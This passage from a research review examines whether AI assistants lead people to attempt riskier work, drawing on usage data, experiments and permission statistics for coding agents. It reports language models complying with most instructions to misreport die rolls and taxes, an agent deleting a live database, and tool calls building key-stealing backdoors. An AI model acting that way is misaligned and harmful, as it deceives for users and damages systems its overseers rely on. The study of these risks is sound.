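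The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as those users send after launch. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries represent future ones for many risks. If they do, a developer could build its test from earlier use or a small trial. Supporters of deployment simulation make the same assumption, but it is more fragile here because a change in queries too small to affect the average can greatly change the worst cases.

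Suppose that after launch one query in 100,000 comes from a new kind of user, and that each of these queries has a 10% chance of producing the dangerous behaviour. This shifts the task mix by 0.001 percentage points. A million queries would include about ten from these users, with a 65% chance that at least one causes a failure. The forecast for the riskiest query was 1.7%. Even if the new users had been present during testing, a test of 1,000 queries would have had only a 1% chance of including one of theirs.

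A developer can instead search for the most dangerous queries, as in a ceiling test. It then has to assume that its testers search at least as well as the most determined user, rather than that future users will resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues think developers could make better decisions by balancing these assumptions. They also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability while people use the model, so that the forecast reflects current queries. That could reveal a gradual rise in risk early enough to act, but it would help much less if the first query from a new kind of user caused the catastrophe.

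## Does having an assistant change what people attempt?

To find out whether having a capable assistant causes people to attempt more dangerous work, researchers have to compare people who have the assistant with similar people who don't. They also have to measure hazard separately from difficulty. Neither ceiling tests nor forecasts from past use show whether the assistant has this effect, because the tests don't measure what people will ask for and the forecasts rely on an assumption about it.

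### Programmers who withheld tasks

Some of the best-known evidence comes from an experiment METR designed to measure speed. In METR's first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with newer tools, covering 57 developers, 143 repositories (software projects) and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they intended to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. This measures the effect of AI on speed, as long as developers submit the work they would normally do.

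Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they held back some tasks from its study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part at all.

An experiment can badly underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten routine tasks that take 4 hours each by hand and 3.6 hours with AI, and two large tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer submits only the routine tasks, the measured saving will be 10% instead of 50%. METR estimated that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time and new recruits 4%, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

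The problem that spoiled METR's measurement of speed also shows that developers' willingness to do a task depended on having AI. Some developers said they attempted different types of task when they had agents, favouring work that agents do well. But METR can't estimate how much AI changed their choices, because developers withheld tasks before the random assignment and there was no group without AI to compare them with. The assignment does help answer the narrower question of whether people finish the tasks they start. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if METR had ruled out AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

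METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with tedious work. It believes that the cut contributed to developers withholding tasks, but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Some withholding began before the cut. A participant in the first experiment later wrote that they hadn't submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

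If this participant was typical, people most want an assistant for their most important work. Some of that work may be hazardous, which would suggest that people do not keep hazardous tasks to themselves. However, a task can also be important because it is valuable or urgent, and METR did not rate tasks by how much damage a mistake could do.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code in February and August. Respondents estimated that, on average, they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. If they were right, they would have done the other 73% anyway, so Claude increased the amount of this work by about 37% (27/73). Since they used Claude in 59%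 of their work, the additional tasks made up roughly 16% of everything they did.

Much of the added work was low-stakes, such as documentation, data dashboards and small tools. Fixes to minor annoyances made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks. Work like this can increase total harm while making the average task safer. For example, if added tasks cause serious harm a tenth as often as the others and make up 27 of every 100 tasks, they raise total harm by about 4% but lower the average harm per task by about 24%.

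Some of the new work was probably more hazardous. One engineer could now work on transactional databases, which typically hold data such as orders and payments. Previously they would have been "scared to touch stuff", and that fear may have been a useful safeguard. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", and Anthropic notes that only an experienced user could have recognised the problem. People who take on unfamiliar work because they have an assistant may lack that experience, so they could cause harm more often than the specialists who used to do that work.

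The transcripts provide better evidence on difficulty. Between February and August, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use, and building new features rose from 14% to 37%. Average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The first two figures are shares of use, so they don't show that staff designed or built more than before. Staff may have planned just as much in February, but without Claude. The models and the product were also changing, and Anthropic had no comparison group.

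Staff still supervised most of the work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. That range was a preset answer in the study's questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, so it also covers people who could delegate nothing. Most said they kept high-level design to themselves, although many expected to hand over more as models improved. They were already giving Claude less input, with the average number of human messages per transcript falling from 6.2 to 4.1.

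The 27% figure is the study's most direct estimate of a causal effect, but it depends on respondents' guesses about what they would have done without Claude. Respondents gave their names to their employer, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to answer. Programmers in METR's first experiment overestimated how much AI sped them up, and people probably find it even harder to estimate which projects they would never have started without AI.

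### Experiments on risk-taking

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of having an assistant, or even of just believing one is there. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (2023), Villa, Kosch and colleagues fitted participants with a cap that records brain activity and told them an AI was using the recordings to adjust inaudible sounds that would sharpen their thinking. The system actually played no sounds. Participants then played a card game in which they gained points for each winning card they turned over but lost 250 or 750 points if they turned over a losing card. They played 20 rounds believing the system was on and 20 believing it was off.

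The 27 people in the analysis expected to score about 480 points with the system and 347 without it, but they did not turn over clearly more cards when they thought it was on. Villa and colleagues found only that the more a person expected to gain from the system, the more extra risk they took with it. The researchers had not assigned those expectations at random, so optimistic participants may have differed in other ways. LMU, the Munich university where several of the researchers worked, overstated this result in the headline of its press release *Use of AI*, which says that the "placebo effect increases risk-taking".

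Other experiments have replicated the rise in expectations but did not test risk-taking. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two earlier experiments with 369 and 100 people. Participants who thought an AI was helping them with word puzzles expected to do better, and still believed afterwards that it had helped. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a false AI label again raised expectations for a pointing task, but participants' ratings after the task were no different.

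In the closest follow-up on risk, a master's thesis titled *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk*, Bagnari de Seabra (2024) randomly gave some of 138 people a real chatbot to consult during a game. In this type of game, players know that one card in a set hides a bomb, and they choose how many cards to reveal. They earn money for each card but lose it all if they reveal the bomb. If a player reveals k of n cards, the average payoff is proportional to k × (1 − k/n), which is highest when k is half of n.

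The chatbot's effect appeared mainly in the second round. Losing the first round made people more cautious if they didn't have the chatbot, but not if they did. This could mean that people with an assistant learn less from a bad outcome. But some of the additional risk was sensible, because the chatbot also seems to have helped people play well. With it, 28% of people made risk-neutral choices, which in this game means they aimed for the highest average payoff, compared with 6% without it.

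Automation can also make people more careful. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), 55 students played a game in which each pump of a balloon earned money but could burst it, and a burst balloon paid nothing. On balloons that didn't burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps when they pressed a key for each pump and 14.8 when a computer pumped until they stopped it. A second experiment suggested that people took less risk with automation because they felt less in control. In a third, however, people took more risk when a decision aid was more reliable, which fits the theory of risk compensation.

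If both results carry over to assistants, people might be wary of an agent that acts alone but become bolder as it makes fewer mistakes. None of these games shows whether an assistant would lead someone to choose a riskier task, because the researchers chose the task and the players, who had little to lose, decided only how much risk to take within it.

### Experiments on cheating

People may also be more willing to do something wrong if a machine does it for them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported ten private die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60. The first study randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct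 a machine to report them.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues assigned people at random, so the method of reporting must have caused these differences. They think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from it without spelling out what the machine should do. Even explicit rules reduced honesty, which they had not expected.

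A second study gave 801 people similar options but let those with access to a machine decide whether to use it. About half delegated whichever type of instruction was available, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so when they could give vague instructions. Vague instructions made cheating easier and users less honest, but they did not lead more people to delegate. If the same is true of assistants, a new product could change how people do a task more than which tasks they bring to it.

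The researchers separately tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how most people instruct a modern assistant. About a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked other people to. In a version about declaring income for tax, they asked machines for slightly more dishonesty, intending them to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

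The larger difference was in whether the agent obeyed. When instructions called for full cheating, people complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models complied with about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. If people delegated to a model instead of another person, dishonest requests would succeed more often even if they became no more common. In the harm formula, this raises the harm rate h(k) without changing the task mix.

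These experiments isolate the effect of a machine and measure a kind of misuse, so they are more relevant to risky use than most productivity research. But the sums were tiny, and the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Developers can also make models less obedient. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the user's instructions, though developers would have to write one for each task. The researchers also gave everyone a task in which cheating paid, so the results don't show that people with an assistant look for chances to cheat. After both doing the task themselves and delegating it to a machine, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

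### Sudden changes in access

When access to an assistant changes suddenly, researchers can see how people's choices change in their ordinary work. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) describes how Manuel Hoffman and four colleagues used the launch of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, to study this. They followed more than 187,000 developers from July 2022 to July 2024. Maintainers of open-source projects qualified for a programme that gave access to Copilot only if they were above a certain threshold, so the researchers could compare those just above it with those just below, who should otherwise have been similar.

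Access to an AI assistant led maintainers to spend more of their effort on coding and less on managing projects. They also worked more independently and explored more unfamiliar projects, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Beyond productivity*. GitHub's *Inside the research* reports that the effects were strongest in the first year but still present after two, so novelty alone doesn't explain them.

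This is strong evidence that an assistant can change what people attempt, at least among experienced programmers near the threshold. It doesn't show whether the new work was more hazardous, because the categories of coding and project management don't distinguish code in a widely used package from code in a hobby project, which can cause far less damage. The shift towards working alone may matter more for safety. GitHub suggests that maintainers could solve problems with AI instead of asking other people, who might have noticed mistakes.

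People can also change their work for reasons that have little to do with an assistant's abilities or their trust in it. *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) studied developers at American public companies after Copilot's launch. Senior developers produced more code, while junior developers created more valuable projects. Ye suggests that because AI made coding ability less impressive to employers, junior developers turned to creative work to show their talent.

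Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT provided a test of what happens when people lose an assistant. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and the ban lasted until late April. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users to compare those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after. If ChatGPT had been leading programmers to attempt harder work, those in Italy should have switched to easier work when they lost it.

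Overall, the ban did not noticeably change what Italians attempted. On an average day, about 4% of users proposed a change to a project's code, and the ban had no measurable effect on this share. The margin of error was about 0.7 percentage points, so the study could have missed a rise or fall of up to a sixth. The proposed changes did not become noticeably shorter, and Italians did not switch to easier problems. There was weak evidence that people who contributed to software packages made fewer proposals and solved fewer easy problems, which Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret as a possible move towards harder tasks.

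The ban was a weak test. GitHub Copilot and other chatbots remained available, and searches for tools to get around the block jumped. *Beyond Code* (2025), which used the same ban, explains why such tools make the measured effect too small. If a share c of users keep their access, then

measured effect = true effect × (1 − c)

If 30% of users got around the ban, a true fall of 10% would look like a fall of 7%. People who had never used ChatGPT dilute the measured effect in the same way.

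Four days is also too short to undo the effects of having had an assistant. Someone who began an ambitious project with ChatGPT in March might have continued it by hand in April. To find out whether they would have started it without ChatGPT, researchers would need a much longer period without access. Even a clear result would be a poor guide to current agents, which can do far more than a chatbot from early 2023.

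Web browsing data cover ordinary households but make it harder to establish cause. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that the share of browsing spent on productive tasks was 25.2 percentage points higher around ChatGPT use than in households that never used it, while the share spent on leisure was 13.7 points lower. The researchers conclude that neither the type of household nor the choice of day explains the link between ChatGPT and productive tasks. But people may open ChatGPT because they already have work to do.

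### A trial that would answer the question

A better experiment would randomly assign people, not tasks, so that participants could not avoid a condition they disliked by withholding tasks. METR is considering this, but warns that even more developers might refuse to take part if they could lose AI for all their work. A company could avoid this problem by letting all its users keep their current assistant and randomly choosing who gets the new model first. This comparison also matters most for a pre-launch estimate, because the company already has records of how people use the old model.

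Researchers would have to record everything participants attempted, including work they did without the assistant. Otherwise, someone who gave the assistant a dangerous task they used to do themselves would seem to have taken on a new risk. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who had to go without language models, is a useful starting point. Participants were asked what they had been about to request, how difficult the task was, how they would do it instead, and whether there was anything they could not complete.

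The diary had questions about difficulty but none about hazard. A trial could add questions about what would happen if the task went wrong and whether anyone could undo the damage. Raters who did not know which model a participant had could then score hazard and difficulty separately. The researchers should also log which permissions people gave the assistant and whether they checked its work.

As the placebo experiments suggest, people might attempt riskier work because the new model is more capable or because they have heard that it is. Researchers could estimate the two effects separately if the company told only half of each group which model they had. If the announcement had a large effect, a developer's marketing could change the task mix before users had learned anything from experience.

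Such a trial would have to be large, because hazardous tasks are rare. Suppose that 1% of tasks are hazardous with the old model, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. If all tasks were independent, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300 tasks

But one person's tasks tend to resemble each other, so each additional task from the same person adds less information. If everyone contributed 50 tasks and the correlation between any two of a person's tasks were 0.1, the required number of tasks would grow by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. Each group would then need about 13,600 tasks from roughly 270 people. METR's second experiment had 57 people in total.

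The trial should last for months, because trust may take hundreds of sessions to develop. It would cover only existing users, but a new model may also attract new ones. To include them, the company could launch the model in different regions in a random order and compare all use in regions that have it with all use in regions that don't yet. This would capture the effects of changes in who uses the assistant as well as changes in individual behaviour, but it would need many regions, and some people would get early access through a VPN, as some Italians apparently did in 2023.

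## Do usage records show riskier tasks over time?

Until someone runs such a trial, the main evidence on how tasks change after launch is the usage data that AI companies publish. The most detailed data come from coding agents. Over time, people have given these agents more valuable work and approved fewer of their actions individually. It is much less clear whether the work has also become more hazardous, because companies have tracked task types and permissions for months but have rarely measured hazard the same way more than once.

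### The work people give a coding agent

Anthropic's June 2026 study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine kinds of work, based on the user's main goal. The mix of work changed considerably over those seven months.

| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
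| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |

Anthropic checked the labels against automatic logs. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This result is reassuring, but the check doesn't test whether the model can distinguish operating software from fixing it.

Operating software means deploying and configuring it, running data pipelines and monitoring systems. It can be more hazardous than writing code because it affects systems that people are using. If an agent writes a faulty function, it usually stays in a file until someone tests it, and the developer can discard it. If the agent deploys that function or changes the settings of a live server, customers may notice within seconds, and the damage may be irreversible. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database by making one call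 to a live system, not by writing bad code.

But not all of this work is dangerous. In its February study of autonomy, Anthropic scored agents' actions for risk. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 out of 10, while routine monitoring averaged 1.1. Both would count as operating software, so either could account for most of the rise from 14% to 21%.

Even if all of it were dangerous, the shift would have a limited effect on average harm. Suppose a session spent operating software is five times as likely to cause serious harm as any other session. Taking the harm rate of the others as 1, the average would rise from

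0.86 × 1 + 0.14 × 5 = 1.56 to 0.79 × 1 + 0.21 × 5 = 1.84

which is an increase of about 18%. A much larger increase would require the work within each kind to become more hazardous, for example if users who had deployed hobby projects began to deploy payment systems.

The estimated value of the work, based on freelance prices, gives some idea of how each kind of work changed. The average rose by 27%, but Anthropic reported rises of about 43% for building new software, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing code. These three kinds made up roughly two thirds of all sessions, so the value of the remaining work must have risen much less, or the mix must have moved towards cheaper kinds of work. Either way, the average understates how much more ambitious the main kinds of coding work became.

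These prices reflect the time and skill a task takes, not the harm a mistake would cause. They are also rough, and Anthropic advises against reading them as literal dollar amounts.

The study also does not show whether individual users became more ambitious. The 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average, so comparing October with April mostly means comparing different people. The study excludes non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person taking part. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and it is probably the least supervised, so the study could miss some of the work that matters most for risk.

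### Risk scores for agents' actions

The February study comes closest to measuring hazard directly. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers use to build their own agents. It had Claude score each call from 1 (no consequences if the action went wrong) to 10 (the action could cause substantial harm), then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Anthropic did not define the levels between 1 and 10, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging how dangerous any one action is.

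Most of the calls were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Some of the highest scores probably came from tests of the model. The group of calls that built backdoors for stealing access keys averaged 6.0, and Anthropic believes many such calls were evaluations. Retrieving patients' medical records, which sounds more like ordinary business, averaged 4.4.

Irreversible actions are not necessarily harmful. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which is usually fine. However, a small share of actions can correspond to a much larger share of tasks. A typical Claude Code session has about four prompts, each of which sets off around ten actions. If 0.8% of those actions were irreversible, and each was independent of the others, the share of sessions with at least one would be

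1 − (1 − 0.008)^40 ≈ 27%

The true share is probably lower, because irreversible actions tend to cluster in the same sessions and customers' agents do different work from Claude Code. But sampling individual calls gives more weight to tasks with many steps. An agent that edits files 200 times counts a hundred times as much as one that makes two calls, the first to look up an account and the second to transfer money out of it.

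The bigger problem for detecting a trend is that the scores cover a single period, late 2025 to early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic forecasts that riskier and more autonomous uses will become more common as agents spread to other fields.

The Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude, provides some evidence of a shift toward riskier tasks. In the March edition, subtitled *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared API traffic in February with traffic three months earlier and picked out two kinds of automated work whose shares had at least doubled. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was trading, which includes monitoring markets and proposing specific investments.

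An agent that trades can lose money quickly, so growth in trading is more worrying than growth in the price of coding work. But a doubled share may still be tiny, and Anthropic chose these examples because they had grown, so the list would leave out hazardous kinds of work whose share fell. Anthropic also could not tell in its February study whether the trades its model ordered took place.

### Approvals and interruptions

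Usage records contain more about how closely users supervise the assistant than about how risky their tasks are. In February, Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions run without manual approval rose from about 20% among newer users to over 40% among those with around 750 sessions, a sign of looser supervision.

Those experienced users were unusual, though. The sample included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have found constant approvals more annoying from the beginning. If so, part of the difference between 20% and 40% comes from who becomes a heavy user rather than from experience.

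Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%, but their reasons suggest that many interruptions had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, they wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the software. This small group offers some support for the view that people prefer to do hazardous work themselves.

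Interrupting is also a poor defence against a single destructive command, which may finish before anyone has read it. It works better when an agent goes wrong gradually over half an hour.

Among API customers, human supervision was less common on harder tasks. Claude identified some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. The difference may arise because users don't want to approve hundreds of steps one at a time, or because experienced users bring more of the complex work.

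Whatever the reason, humans are less involved in complex tasks. If complex tasks grew from 20% to 40% of a mix of only these two kinds, average human involvement would fall from 83% to 79%, even if nobody changed how they supervised a given task. A developer that measured only the average might conclude that users had become careless.

By the summer of 2026, many users of Claude Code had turned off some of its requests for approval. In its August post on auto mode, which replaces manual approval with an automated check, Anthropic gave several figures for June:

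| Setting or behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users with a rule letting some shell commands run without approval | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with permission checks bypassed | 25% |

Most of the rules were broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same thing. The share of users with such a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

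This increase is the clearest evidence in the records that users loosened supervision over time. New users start without rules, so rapid user growth should have slowed the increase or hidden it. But a rule normally stays in place until someone deletes it, so the share can rise even in a month when users became no more trusting. Someone who writes one rule in March to avoid a tedious prompt still counts in June.

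When Claude Code asked for permission, users approved 97% of the prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users stopped reading the prompts. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. They seem much more willing to challenge a plan than an individual command. Reviewing plans is a sensible way to prevent wasted work but a less reliable way to prevent accidents, because a plan to clean up unused storage looks the same whether or not the agent later deletes the wrong volume.

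The distinction between plans and commands also appears in the June study of 400,000 sessions, where people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only about 20% of the decisions on how to carry them out, such as which commands to run. Anthropic's agent did more on its own for more expert users. It took about five actions per prompt from users rated as novices and about twelve per prompt from those rated as experts. Part of the loosening therefore comes from people who know enough to give precise instructions.

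Even the planning decisions may be less independent than they look. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Anthropic randomly assigned which option the agent would favour on questions of judgement, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, a shared preference for the better answer can't explain the agreement. A classifier applied to a transcript of such a session might well credit the human with a decision that the agent had largely determined.

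People may also check less because there is too much to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. An AI company is an extreme case, but the same problem applies elsewhere. If the agents' output doubles and the time for reading it stays the same, the share that people read falls by half, however cautious they are.

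Fewer human interventions can mean that an agent needs less correction. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, according to Anthropic's February study. This improvement may explain why staff intervened less.

Changes in approval have been harder to interpret since August 14, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, this default applies to sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Most people keep default settings, so if manual approvals fall sharply in the records for late 2026, the main cause will probably be Anthropic's decision rather than growing trust among users. The effect on the harm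 rate will depend on how good the automated check is.

### Severe harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's best evidence that the automated check is safer in practice is a comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Severe here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a model graded the harm. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic examined.

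Users chose the mode themselves, however, so the gap may reflect differences in the tasks. A cautious developer might use auto mode for a test project and switch to manual approval before touching customers' data. Anthropic encourages something like this by still recommending that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Suppose that severe harm occurs in 20% of flagged sessions that involve live systems and in 1% of the rest, whichever mode the user chose. If live systems were involved in 28% of manual sessions but only 7% of automatic ones, the rates would be

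manual: 0.28 × 20% + 0.72 × 1% ≈ 6.3%

automatic: 0.07 × 20% + 0.93 × 1% ≈ 2.3%

Differences in the tasks would then explain almost the whole gap, and the automated check would have prevented nothing. The bias could also run the other way if people choose auto mode for long, ambitious jobs, which give an agent more chances to do damage. In that case, the raw comparison would understate how much damage the check prevents.

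Looking only at flagged sessions can also mislead. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, and missed no severe harm, then severe harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones. Auto mode would be slightly worse overall, despite its much lower rate among flagged sessions.

The change of default in August offers a way to separate the effect of the check from the effect of users' choice of tasks. Users on the Pro, Max and Team plans moved to auto mode unless they had set another default, while Enterprise customers at first still had to opt in. Anthropic could compare how the rate of severe harm changed in the two groups over the following weeks. Users on different plans would still bring different tasks, but the timing of the switch would not depend on what they were working on. The comparison would need to cover all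 sessions or a random sample of them, not just those the safety systems flagged.

### How newcomers can hide escalation

Chat records appear to contradict the idea that people bring more demanding work over time. In the March Economic Index, Anthropic estimated the value of a task from the average hourly wage of American workers who do it. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average value for conversations on Claude.ai, its chat product, fell from $49.30 to $47.90. The average education needed to write users' prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, with more questions about sport, the weather and home maintenance.

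People who had used Claude for longer brought harder tasks. For each additional year since signing up, users' prompts reflected almost one more year of schooling. People who had joined a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. Those with at least six months' experience were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work.

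Both patterns can occur together because new users lower the average. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this could hide a rise in hazardous work.

| | Tasks before | Hazardous share before | Tasks after | Hazardous share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing users | 10,000 | 5% | 10,000 | 6% |
| New users | 0 | – | 10,000 | 2% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 5% | 20,000 | 4% |

The number of hazardous tasks from existing users rises from 500 to 600. New users bring mostly trivial requests, so the hazardous share of all tasks falls from 5% to 4%, even though the total number of hazardous tasks grows from 500 to 800. An analyst who looked only at the share would report that use had become safer.

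More generally, let w be the newcomers' share of tasks, n their hazardous share, and e₀ and e₁ the existing users' hazardous share before and after. Then

change in the average = (1 − w) × (e₁ − e₀) + w × (n − e₀)

The first product is escalation and the second is the composition effect. In the example, they are +0.5 and −1.5 percentage points. If a company publishes only the average, readers see the sum, −1 percentage point, and cannot recover the two parts.

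Something like this may have happened in Claude Code. From October to January, the longest turns grew steadily, while almost every percentile of turn length below the 99th stayed about the same. Anthropic considers this stability normal for a fast-growing product, because inexperienced users give the agent less freedom. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suspects this was partly because of the new users and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

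It would be a mistake, though, to treat the difference between old and new users as a measure of escalation. People who still use an assistant after a year are those who found it worth keeping. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom half bring hazardous work 6% of the time and half 2% of the time, and that none of them ever changes. The average is 4%. If 40 of the heavier users remain after a year but only 10 of the lighter ones, the average among those who remain is

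(40 × 6% + 10 × 2%) ÷ 50 = 5.2%

This looks like a 30% increase with experience, even though no user moved to riskier tasks. Early adopters may also have differed from the start. For instance, more of them may have been programmers. Anthropic acknowledges both problems.

In a related finding, Anthropic reported that experienced users' conversations succeeded more often, and it tried to rule out some simpler explanations. The advantage was about 5 percentage points overall, 3 when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 after it also accounted for the model, country and purpose. These adjustments help account for differences in the tasks but don't correct for people who tried Claude, failed and left.

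The link between experience and supervision was also different in chat, where longer-term users were more likely to work through a task with Claude in several rounds and less likely to hand it over with a single instruction. This suggests that experience does not always lead people to delegate more. Perhaps chat users learn that going back and forth produces better text, while users of a coding agent learn which commands they can safely stop approving.

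Average value also fell because programmers were moving their work from Claude.ai to Claude Code. Work that leaves one product's records may reappear in another's with less supervision. In a later edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and in Cowork, an agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more within the same kind of task, and the rest because they used the products for different things.

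For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that all used Sonnet models, so better models don't fully explain it. People who prefer to delegate may choose Claude Code. But if the product also encourages delegation, a user who moves from chat to an agent would supervise less even while bringing the same kinds of tasks. In the harm formula, h would rise while p stayed the same.

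Weekly and seasonal changes in usage can also be mistaken for long-term trends. Personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more about medical matters, investments and their emotions. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions of the Economic Index each used about a week of data, which is long enough to include a weekend but too short to show seasonal changes. Part of the change between November and February was seasonal, since coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations while students in some countries were on holiday.

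### Work outside people's own fields

Some usage records cover people doing work they would once have left to a specialist. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from Americans in eight groups of occupations, such as sales, finance and law. They had a model match each message to a work activity in a government database, then checked which occupations traditionally do that activity.

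Most of the messages, 61.5%, concerned generic work such as writing emails. Another 21.8% were specific to the user's own occupation and 16.8% to someone else's, so 43.5% of occupation-specific messages were outside the user's field. Engineering tasks made up roughly a fifth of the occupation-specific messages from people in finance and customer service.

This could raise the harm rate if people outside a field miss mistakes that a specialist would catch. A marketer who asks for help with a broken website may not know that the suggested command also removes its security settings. The problem could be worse in small companies, where there may be no specialist to ask. Among people with a typical volume of messages, work outside their field made up 18.9% of the total in workspaces with two to five ChatGPT accounts and 16.3% in those with more than a hundred.

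Evidence from Claude Code suggests that users' knowledge of the task matters more to their success than their occupation. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved the goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. In sessions that produced code, users in software occupations reached this standard 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The gap was larger when users were grouped by the model's rating of their skill at the task. Across all sessions, novices succeeded 15% of the time, and users rated intermediate or better succeeded 28% to 33% of the time.

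Failed sessions are not necessarily harmful, however. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for others. A novice who gives up has probably lost only some time, but one who puts a plausible result into use could do more damage, and that session might count as a success.

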